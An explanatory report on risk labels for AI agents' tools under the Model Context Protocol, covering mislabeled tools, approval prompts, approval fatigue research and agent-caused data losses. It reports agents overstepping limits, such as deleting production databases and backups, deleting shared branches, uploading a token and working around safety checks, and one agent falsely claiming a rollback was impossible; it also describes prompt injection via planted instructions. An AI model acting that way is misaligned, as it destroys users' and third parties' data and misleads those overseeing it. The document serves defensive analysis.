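# The costs of labeling an AI agent's tools too safe or too dangerous

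## What does a risk label on a tool decide, and in which two ways can it be wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software runs on the model's behalf, such as one that reads a file, sends a message or deletes a record. Some tools can do irreversible damage, so some applications that run agents ask the user for permission before certain calls. An application can choose which calls need permission by checking each tool's risk label, which is a statement about what the tool can do, usually that it only reads data or that it can destroy something.

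A risk label can make a tool look safer than it is, in which case a harmful call runs with nobody watching. It can also make a tool look too dangerous, so that the application interrupts the user unnecessarily. A user who meets enough of these interruptions may stop reading them or turn them off.

### From a request to an approval prompt

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old files. The user types this request into an application called the host, which runs the model, forwards its tool calls and may ask the user before forwarding them. A separate program, the server, has access to the files and offers the host two tools, `list_files` and `delete_file`. The host and server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting hosts to tools. MCP documents also use the term "client" for the component inside the host that communicates with one server.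 The host makes any decision that these documents assign to the client.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, defines the messages between the host and the server. The host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description, input format and, optionally, annotations, which include the risk label. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, say `list_files` with the folder "Downloads". The host sends this choice to the server as a `tools/call` request, which is a tool call in the strict sense, and the server returns the file names. Next the model picks `delete_file` with the argument "budget-2019.xlsx". Before forwarding that request, the host can show an approval prompt, a dialog that shows the tool's name and the file's name and lets the user allow or refuse the call. If the user refuses, the request never reaches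 the server and the file is not deleted.

The specification recommends prompts of this kind but does not require them. There "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a call, and technical standards use "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol makes the host responsible for consent and user authorization, so the host decides whether to ask. A host that prompted before every call would follow the recommendation, but a clean-up job may need dozens of listings for each deletion, and a prompt before a listing protects no file. The label gives the host a reason to run `list_files` without asking and to prompt before `delete_file`.

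### The four hints and their defaults

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has had four yes-or-no fields that a server's author can set to label each tool's risk. The meanings and defaults below come from the protocol's schema, and the host behavior comes from a post on its blog.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default if the author leaves it out | What a host may do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
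| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, where false would mean that it only adds | true | Show a warning before the call runs |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Distrust the output, which may carry hostile text |

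The second and third hints apply only when the first is false, because a read-only tool makes no changes that could be destructive or repeated. A careful author would mark `list_files` as read-only and `delete_file` as not read-only, destructive and idempotent. `delete_file` is idempotent because deleting a file that is already gone has no further effect. Both tools work on one machine's files, so `openWorldHint` would be false for both.

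If the author sets no labels, `list_files` and `delete_file` both count by default as able to make changes, destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside world. A host that honors these defaults asks for approval before running either tool, while a host that ignores them may run both without asking. An omitted label can therefore lead to either kind of error, depending on the host's policy. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits. They found that the code editor VS Code skips the prompt for tools marked read-only and that the coding agent Codex CLI decides from several hints together, while most of the 41 had no approval step by default.

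The word "hint" comes from an argument among the protocol's developers. According to the blog post, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, asked during the original review how a host could use a flag it had no reason to trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by making every field a hint, which hosts must treat as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and letting each host decide how much weight to give it. The protocol does not check hints against a tool's behavior. An author can set `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files, and the host will receive that value like any other.

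A label that calls a tool safe needs a trustworthy source, because a host that relies on a false "read-only" label removes the user's only chance to stop the call. The source of a "destructive" label matters less, since a false one wastes only a moment of the user's time. The same post reports that in practice most hosts trust a server simply because the user installed it, and draw no finer distinction.

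### Where labels come from

The most direct source of a label is the tool's author, who knows the code and declares what the tool does. If the author has declared nothing, or if a host or registry does not rely on the declaration, someone has to infer the label from the tool's name, description or code.

Each of these sources can mislead. Names and descriptions are easy to read, but a rule-based program that relied largely on them failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools in 40 code repositories that Yao and colleagues listed in full. Descriptions also don't always match the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers and found a mismatch in 9.93% of the pairs. One of their constructed examples is a tool with the description "Search local files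 by name" whose code deletes the file. Most of the mismatches they measured were milder, typically a description that mentions a function the code lacks, so the 9.93% helps in judging how far to trust descriptions in general but is a poor guide to how many tools hide a deletion. Code is the best evidence of the three, though a tool's behavior often depends on helper functions and outside services that a reader of its main function will not see.

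Inference of this kind gives a probability. Take a third tool, `sync_folder`, with the description "Keeps two folders identical." It may only copy new files to the second folder, or it may also delete files there that the first folder lacks. A reader with only the name and description might put the chance of deletion at 30%. But the host needs a yes or no, so somebody must set a threshold, the estimated probability of danger above which a tool is labeled dangerous. `sync_folder` would be labeled safe at a threshold of 50% but would trigger a prompt at 10%. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous tools but also flags more harmless ones, and no threshold avoids this tradeoff without better evidence about the tools.

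### Two errors, two rates and a base rate

Comparing a tool's label with what the tool can actually do gives four cases. The table assumes the host prompts the user for every tool labeled dangerous and for no others.

| | Label: dangerous | Label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool can do harm** | Correct. The user sees a prompt before `delete_file` runs. | Under-labeling, a false negative. `delete_file` carries a read-only label and runs unseen. |
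| **Tool is harmless** | Over-labeling, a false positive. The user must approve `list_files`. | Correct. `list_files` runs without a prompt. |

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous tools that the host treats as safe. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless tools that the host treats as dangerous. These rates have different denominators, so the percentages alone don't show which error is more common. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all tools that are dangerous.

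In an invented collection of 1,000 tools with a base rate of 10%, 100 tools are dangerous and 900 are harmless. If the labeling has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%, 20 dangerous tools run without a warning, while 80 dangerous tools and 90 harmless ones trigger prompts. More than half of the 170 flagged tools are therefore harmless, even though the labeling wrongly flags only one harmless tool in ten. With a base rate of 2% and the same error rates, 16 dangerous tools and 98 harmless ones would trigger prompts, so about 86% of the flagged tools would be harmless. A user's experience of a labeling scheme thus depends heavily on the base rate, which the scheme does not control.

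"Dangerous" also needs a definition. MCP's schema defines it narrowly, contrasting destructive changes with additive ones. An email only adds a message, so on a literal reading an author could mark a `send_email` tool non-destructive, even though nobody can recall the email afterwards. Yao and colleagues used a broader definition, under which a tool is destructive if some call to it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A "non-destructive" label on `send_email` is correct under MCP's definition but a false negative under the broader one, so anyone who reports an error rate has to choose a definition first.

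### A label for the tool or a judgment on the call

As the phrase "some call to it" in that wider test implies, a label covers everything a tool might do, while the user cares about what it is about to do. `delete_file` is labeled destructive whether the agent is removing a temporary file or the only copy of a thesis. The gap is wider for general-purpose tools such as `execute_sql`, one of the specification's examples, which takes any database query as its argument. A query that counts rows does no harm, but one that drops a table may destroy data that a business needs. The only accurate label for the tool is therefore destructive, and if most of its queries only read data, most of the resulting prompts will be needless. So an accurate label can still produce false positives when one counts calls instead of tools. Counting calls also changes the base rate. In the clean-up example, half of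 the tools are dangerous, but if the agent lists fifty folders and deletes one file, only about 2% of the calls are.

Context can also change the risk of a tool whose own effects never vary. The blog post uses the example of `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. It draws on the "lethal trifecta", a term coined by software developer Simon Willison for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. In a session with all three, an attacker who plants instructions in a single web page or calendar entry may get the agent to read the user's mail and send it out. No label on `search_emails` can capture this danger, because it comes from the other tools present.

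The alternative is an action classifier, which judges each call when the model proposes it, based on the call's arguments and the user's request. The coding agent Qwen Code, one of the hosts in the audit by Yao and colleagues, uses a language model for this. A classifier can tell the temporary file from the thesis, but it has to judge every call correctly, whereas a person can check a fixed label once, before any agent uses the tool, and recheck it when the server changes its list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has only fixed labels for now, though the charter of its Tool Annotations Interest Group lists annotations that a server would supply at run time among the extensions under consideration.

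### How authors label their tools today

Two measurements from the summer of 2026 show what hosts receive. Both start from the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the registry on July 27 and sent a `tools/list` request to all 9,234 servers that offer a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. A single publisher, pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of them (45.0%) and set all four hints on every one, so its practices heavily influence some of the totals but do not affect others.

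| Share of tools | All 98,291 | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No hint at all | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a tool that is not read-only | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

In the first column, three tools in four carry some label. Excluding the one publisher lowers the figure to barely more than half, which is a better guide to how authors in general behave. The last row hardly changes with that exclusion. Authors declare about one tool in thirty destructive, and roughly three in four of the tools for which the destructive hint is meaningful are labeled "non-destructive".

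A host that follows the defaults must treat every tool without hints as destructive. Among tools outside the largest publisher, 47.2% have no hints and 3.2% are explicitly labeled destructive, so such a host would treat at least half of them as destructive. More than nine in ten of those would be treated that way only because their authors left the fields empty.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly drew 400 servers that run on the user's own machine from one widely used packaging format and tried to start each once, without repairs or passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. Servers annotated either all of their tools (72 servers) or none of them (122). A missing label is therefore weak evidence about the particular tool, since it mostly reflects whether the server's author used annotations at all. Afsar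 ran the same test on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers and found 41.5% of tools unannotated, so surveys of well-known servers make labeling look more complete than it is.

The 58.8% covers local servers and the 26.0% covers remote ones, and much of the gap between them disappears when the largest publisher is excluded. A more basic limit is that both studies record only what tool authors declare. Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, Afsar called none that could have side effects, and neither study compared the hints with the code. The 3.1% therefore does not estimate the base rate, and neither study provides a false-negative or false-positive rate. For example, both studies would have counted a `delete_file` tool marked read-only as an annotated tool, without detecting the error.

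## What is lost when a destructive tool is labeled read-only?

Suppose the file server's developer copies the annotations of `list_files` to `delete_file` and forgets to change `readOnlyHint` from true to false. The server still works, but every host that connects to it receives the wrong label.

### From the wrong label to the missing file

In the clean-up example, the model again picks `delete_file` for "budget-2019.xlsx", which is the only copy. This time the host reads the false read-only label and forwards the call without a dialog, so the user has no chance to refuse.

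Without a prompt, the agent can also act faster. A host can run several read-only calls at once, because calls that change nothing cannot interfere with each other, so forty mislabeled deletions might finish before the user has read the first line of the agent's report. The host may also repeat calls that fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes tools marked idempotent as safe to retry after a failure, and a tool that only reads is always idempotent. Deleting the same spreadsheet twice does no extra harm, but a tool that deletes the oldest file in a folder would delete another file each time the host repeated the call.

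Afterwards, the user has little reason to check for a deletion. If the host's log highlights calls by risk label, the deletion appears there as an ordinary read. The server's log may not help either. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists the lack of structured logs that record the arguments of high-risk actions as a common security mistake in MCP servers. The user may therefore not discover the loss until they need the spreadsheet. That delay can make the loss permanent if, for example, a backup service keeps deleted files for 30 days and the user notices on day 40.

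### Safeguards that read the same label

Other protections besides the confirmation prompt often depend on the label. According to the review checklist for the MCP server directory run by Anthropic, Claude's developer, the hints determine automatic permissions in Claude, so read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt. A cautious user might add a second safeguard on the server's side, such as the read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server, which withholds every tool able to change a repository. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* examined the source code in July 2026 and found that the server identifies these tools by their `ReadOnlyHint` field. A write tool wrongly marked read-only would therefore stay available in that mode, and a host that trusted the same hint would run it without asking.

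A false label can also affect a proxy between host and server. *Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026) describes how MCPProxy converts the hints into three permission levels, for reading, writing and destroying. MCPProxy would put a delete tool falsely labeled read-only in the reading level, which an administrator is most likely to grant freely.

Safeguards that rely on the same label protect less than independent ones, because they all fail when the label is wrong. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of dangerous tools will both miss only 1% of them, but if both rely on one hint that is wrong for 10% of dangerous tools, they will both miss that entire 10%. A correct destructive label may not help, since a host that follows the schema literally ignores it when the tool is also falsely labeled read-only. Codex CLI is stricter and prompts the user when a tool carries both labels.

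Protections that don't depend on the label still work. A password or access token that permits only reading still blocks the deletion, and a host that prompts before every call still prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an action classifier checks calls to external tools. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some calls skip the classifier, including those to a fixed list of built-in tools that cannot modify anything. A mistake in that list would have the same effect as a false label.

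The server itself could also ask the user to confirm, through a message that the host displays, but few servers do. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step on the server, and that most of the rest accept a confirmation value that the model can fill in without asking anyone.

### Why a wrong label outlasts a missed prompt

If a destructive tool is falsely labeled read-only, hosts that rely on that label won't ask users to approve any of its calls until somebody corrects the label. A user who hastily approves one bad deletion, by contrast, may well refuse the next. If 500 users of these hosts each have an agent that calls a mislabeled `delete_file` four times a month, and the error lasts three months, the agents will make 6,000 deletions that no user was asked to approve.

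A single mistake can also affect thousands of tools at once when a publisher reuses the same labels. Trofimov and Novikov found that one publisher is behind 45% of remote tools. It gave most of them an identical set of hints, which declares them read-only, though nobody has shown that these labels are wrong.

A correct label can also become false. A developer might change an `export_report` tool to delete the source data after each export, but leave its annotations as they were. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of MCP servers, notes that the registry does not keep versions of tool definitions, so nobody can detect such a change from registry data. Even in the fields that the registry does version, 40.6% of the servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. When a label is corrected on a remote server, each host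 receives the fix with its next `tools/list` request, but a copy on a user's own machine keeps the wrong label until the user updates it.

### How often authors mislabel tools, and what directories require

Yao and colleagues compared annotations with code in published servers and found destructive tools labeled read-only or non-destructive. Among the destructive tools that their search program flagged, about 5% had such a label and also lacked confirmation on the server. Including the destructive tools that the program missed raised the share to at least 10.6%. These figures combine both kinds of false label, so the share falsely labeled read-only is smaller. The study also defined "destructive" broadly enough to include sending messages. It did not look for resulting losses.

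The companies that run the large tool directories require correct hints before they list a tool. Anthropic's directory policy requires all applicable annotations. Its checklist calls for the destructive hint on any tool that modifies or deletes data, and reviewers reject tools that mix reading and writing, such as a general `api_request` tool that takes the method as an argument. Splitting such a tool makes it possible to label each part accurately. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, for tools in ChatGPT and Codex, require developers to set three of the four hints explicitly. They classify deletion, overwriting, cancellation and irreversible messages as destructive, and a tool can still count as destructive if its actions can be undone. Under these guidelines, the `send_email` tool is destructive, whereas MCP's definition leaves its status unclear.

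False hints are harder for reviewers to catch than missing ones, because reviewers have to know what the tool does. According to Anthropic's help pages, missing annotations are the most common problem and account for 30% of rejections. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists hints that do not appear to match a tool's behavior among the common reasons for rejection. At least one developer has received this objection and asked about it on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*.

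Reviews of this kind can still miss changes made after approval. OpenAI periodically fetches each server's tool definitions and checks any changes, but it keeps only the definitions, not the server's code. If an author changes what `export_report` does without changing its description or hints, that comparison won't detect it. Anthropic lists new servers after an automatic scan by default, and its reviewers run a functional test of each tool only for servers it selects for closer review.

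Requiring every hint may do some harm if nobody checks the values. Under the protocol's defaults, an empty field would trigger a prompt. An author who carelessly fills it in to pass the review can wrongly mark the tool "read-only", removing that prompt.

### Three losses of production data

In each of the three losses below, an agent deleted data that a live service depended on, and no person stopped the call. So they are the best evidence of the damage an unseen destructive call can do, even though none of them came from a wrong label.

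In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for writing and running software. The agent deleted his live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change code without permission. The agent then wrongly said that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a news report that dates the deletion to "late last week" and credits Replit with the recovery, so the outage lasted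 days at most. The harm to Lemkin was mainly lost time and worry.

The second case involved Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code to help move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, according to *How I Dropped Our Production Database* in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Fortune (2026) reported that a setup mistake on a new laptop left the agent unable to tell the live system from duplicates it could safely delete, and that the agent erased the live system. According to Grigorev's announcement, which deepakness reproduced in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, this deleted two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with the automatic snapshots that should have served as backups. Amazon's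 support staff helped him restore the data within about a day, but students had no access to the platform in the meantime. Grigorev now pays 10% more for AWS, according to the full title of his account.

The largest loss to outsiders came in 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds with one request to the hosting company Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of customer data. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. In the meantime, the rental firms, which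 had no part in choosing the agent, had to work without the software they relied on.

In all three cases, the cause was a missing or unused approval step. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing forced the deletion to wait for his approval. Terraform shows a plan of its changes before it applies them, but Grigorev let Claude Code produce and apply the plan without reviewing it himself, according to an explanation of his that a reader quoted in a 2026 discussion started by dsr12. At PocketOS, the agent sent its request straight to Railway's API, which carried out deletions without a confirmation step.

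A correct risk label would have changed little in these setups, since a label protects data only if a program acts on the label. Yao and colleagues audited 41 hosts and found that 32 show no prompt by default, so a false read-only label removes no prompt on those hosts. This may partly explain why the well-known losses involve missing gates. False labels will matter more as more hosts begin to rely on labels.

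### Harmful calls from an agent that is trying to help

A wrong label does damage only if the agent also makes a tool call that the user would have refused. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such behavior and attributes its published examples to agents that were too eager rather than hostile. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base), perhaps meaning only those on the local machine. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a name pattern. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In other logged cases, the agent tried to change the structure of a production database, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, or worked around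 a safety check or an access limit.

Wrong labels did not cause these incidents either, but the incidents show what a user loses when a false read-only label removes the confirmation prompt. "Clean up old branches" is vague, and the user cannot know how the agent has understood it until the agent names its targets. If a confirmation prompt lists branches on the shared server, the user can see the misunderstanding and correct it before the agent deletes anything. Without the prompt, the user would find out only after the branches were gone.

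### What sets the size of a loss

The most important factor is whether anyone can undo the action, which often depends on details outside the tool. When a customer deleted a storage volume in Railway's web dashboard, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours and the customer could cancel it, as Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog. The same deletion through the programming interface was immediate. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume this way on April 13, 2026, and an employee replied that the deletion was permanent. PocketOS nevertheless got its data back, so recovery from a "permanent" deletion was possible but depended on an exceptional effort by Railway. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to more deletions.

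Backups help only if the call that deletes the data cannot delete them too. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the backups the owners had counted on disappeared with the data. A copy in another account, which the agent's password could not access, would have let the owners recover with little trouble.

Users often underestimate a tool's reach, which is how much a single call or a short series of calls can affect. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's account, since deleted from Reddit, of an agent that was cleaning out a test folder in September 2026. The folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary subfolders but led to the developer's working files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also deleted the project's stored history. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a classifier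 inside the company stopped an agent that was about to end processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have taken down training jobs on hundreds of specialized processors.

Losses are greater still when they fall on people other than the user. A developer who loses a scratch file can judge the damage and accept the risk next time. The rental firms that depended on PocketOS could do neither, and the developer's own estimate may never include their losses. Timing can also matter. In October 2026, an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

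These factors can multiply one another, so losses vary enormously in size. Anthropic's severity scale for agent actions, for instance, runs from 0 for an overwritten scratch file, through 7 for deleted rows in a production database, to 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful calls cost $50 each in lost work and the other one costs $500,000. The average is then about $5,050, and the single large loss accounts for 99% of it. A team that had seen only the first fifty incidents would probably put the average at $50, about a hundred times too low, even if it had recorded every incident correctly.

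The published cases have the opposite bias because small losses, such as a lost scratch file, don't make the news. These cases show how bad a loss can get, but they can't be used to estimate the average loss.

### Why most wrong labels do no visible harm

A skeptic could reply that this overstates the danger of a wrong label, because agents seldom make the harmful call. Users wanted most of the deletions, so a prompt beforehand would have changed nothing, and some mislabeled tools are never called.

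For the individual user this is largely right. Suppose one in 1,000 calls to the mislabeled `delete_file` is a deletion the user would have refused. Each of the 500 users, making 12 calls over three months, then has about a 1.2% chance of losing something, and nearly 99% will have no reason to suspect the label. Across all 6,000 calls, however, the expected number of unwanted deletions is six. The tool's author is responsible for all six, though each affected user sees only one and may blame the model.

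The rate of one in 1,000 also depends on the model, on how clearly users state their requests and on whether the agent reads text that an attacker has planted. When Yao and colleagues planted instructions to delete a second note, one of five models never tried to carry them out and another tried in every run. A user can quickly switch from the first model to the second, but the tool's label won't change.

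## Do people still read approval prompts when most of them are needless?

Suppose the file server's developer makes the opposite mistake and labels `list_files` destructive. When the agent lists fifty folders and deletes one file, the user sees 51 approval prompts, and only the deletion prompt can protect anything. The other fifty take up some of the user's time and may also lead to the loss of the file, because somebody who has just approved fifty listings may approve the deletion of "budget-2019.xlsx" without reading its name.

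Research on alarms, browser warnings and coding agents suggests that people stop reading prompts when most are needless, but heed warnings that are rare and usually right.

### What a needless prompt costs directly

Dismissing a dialog takes very little time. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how long Chrome users spent on warnings that the browser could not verify a website's identity. Of the users who went on to the site, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who turned back took longer, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds. If an agent's prompt takes two seconds, a hundred needless prompts take up a little over three minutes, in addition to interrupting the user's other work a hundred times.

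The agent can lose much more time than the user, because it waits until somebody answers. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this default kept users from starting a large task and walking away. If a user starts the clean-up and goes to lunch for 45 minutes, a prompt before the first listing can leave the agent idle the whole time.

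According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. That figure shows how often prompts used to stop the agent, but not how much work the interruptions prevented. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But those customers chose the mode themselves, and busy developers may have been the most likely to choose it, so having fewer prompts may explain only part of the difference.

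### How people learn to ignore a warning

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as access to text messages, just before the user installed it. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), asked 308 users in an online survey what they had looked at before their last installation, and 17.5% mentioned permissions. People may exaggerate their caution in a survey, so the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security. The researchers excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew the list existed, and ten had never noticed it.

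Of the ten participants who knew about the list but did not look at it, three volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped. Another participant had once worried about apps that asked for her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many did. About 90% of apps requested some permission, so users could learn almost nothing from a request about whether an app was unusual. Felt and colleagues suspected warning fatigue. The same problem with an agent's prompts is usually called approval fatigue, which means that a reviewer pays less attention as approval prompts accumulate.

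A few people's recollections are weak evidence for such a decline, but Akhawe and Felt found a pattern consistent with it in a much larger sample. Users dismissed the most common of Chrome's three main kinds of warning about a website's identity more often and faster than the other two.

| Reason for the warning | Share of these warnings | Share dismissed | About half of the clicks came within |
|---|---|---|---|
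| Unknown issuer of the site's certificate | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Certificate names a different site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Certificate has expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

Frequency may not be the whole explanation. Akhawe and Felt point out that an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, which may surprise users into paying attention.

People who are used to approving harmless prompts can approve dangerous ones out of habit when the two look alike. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs more or less automatically if the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. An agent's prompts resemble one another even more closely. The dialog for `delete_file` may have the same layout as the fifty before it and differ by only a few words.

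### Unreliable alarms

People also deliberately adjust to an alarm that is often wrong. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so responded to either all of the alarms or none.

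Matching is a poor way to catch real emergencies. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, and the true ones can't be told from the false. Someone who answers 25 at random will answer about six true ones and miss the other 19. A user who treated an agent's prompts the same way would closely read only the share they expected to be dangerous. In the clean-up example that share is about one in fifty, so the user would have about a 2% chance of reading the dangerous prompt.

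That calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiment, since Bliss and colleagues tested no alarm that was true less than a quarter of the time. A prompt also names the tool and the file, which a bare alarm does not, so a glance may be enough to notice the word "delete". Psychologists have used pictures to study whether people notice such clues when they have almost never needed to.

### Rare targets

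Airport screeners looking for knives and radiologists looking for tumors usually have nothing to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reproduced this situation in the laboratory by asking people to search for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They found that rarity by itself made people much less accurate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that in later experiments of this kind, making targets rarer without changing anything else raised the share that people missed from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

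Extreme rarity may have an even stronger effect. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to adjust to each item's frequency separately. If users of agents do the same, someone who has learned to watch for deletions may still approve a kind of harmful action they have never seen, such as uploading a password to a public site.

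A reviewer's catch rate, the probability of refusing a dangerous action when asked about it, could fall for two reasons. The reviewer may become worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, an ability psychologists call sensitivity, or may demand more evidence before calling an action dangerous, a threshold they call the criterion. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see which one changes when targets become rare. The criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. So people could still recognize rare targets about as well as before, but had become reluctant to report them.

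In the standard model of such judgments, a reviewer with fairly good sensitivity (two standard deviations between harmless and dangerous cases) and a neutral criterion would refuse 84% of dangerous calls and 16% of harmless ones. An equally sensitive but more lenient reviewer, who needs stronger evidence of danger before refusing, might refuse only 50% of dangerous calls and about 2% of harmless ones. If 10 of 1,000 calls are dangerous, the neutral reviewer makes about 159 mistakes, nearly all of them needless refusals. The lenient reviewer makes only about 28, but approves five dangerous calls instead of one or two. Someone who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore become more lenient as danger becomes rarer. This is a mistake only if a missed danger does far more harm than a needless refusal, as it does when the call deletes the only copy of a file.

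The shift may be smaller with agents. Smaller studies in the pool tended to report larger shifts, so the average is probably too high. The shift was also larger when participants learned after each picture whether they had been right, and users who approve a call seldom get such clear feedback. In some related tasks, people who judged single items without feedback shifted the other way and began to count milder cases as members of the rare category. An approval prompt is arguably closer to those tasks than to a search through a cluttered picture. Experience may not reduce the shift, however, since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professional screeners.

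### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Researchers can measure a reviewer's catch rate more directly by showing a dangerous command to people who are approving an agent's work. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for most plans.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment created only for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage.

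Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, whereas Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. With so many testers, the margin of error on the human result is only about two percentage points either way.

About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session cannot explain why about 83% approved the command early on. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving prompts after months of using similar tools. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened to a test machine.

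The design also leaves some doubt about the cause of the drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The comparison is fair if the command's timing was random, but Anthropic's article does not say whether it was. If it was not, the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Willison describes every participant as having had the same experience, which suggests there was no comparison group. A group that saw only a few prompts, all worth reading, would have shown how much of the failure came from needless prompts.

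Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making that product the default, so it would be valuable for an outside group to repeat the study with its own choice of commands. The artificial setting is probably a bigger reason to doubt the number itself. Akhawe and Felt reviewed earlier laboratory studies of browser warnings and found reasons to think people are less careful in a laboratory than at home. In one study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of 57 participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those who had to enter their own passwords did. The testers in Anthropic's study likewise had none of their own files at risk.

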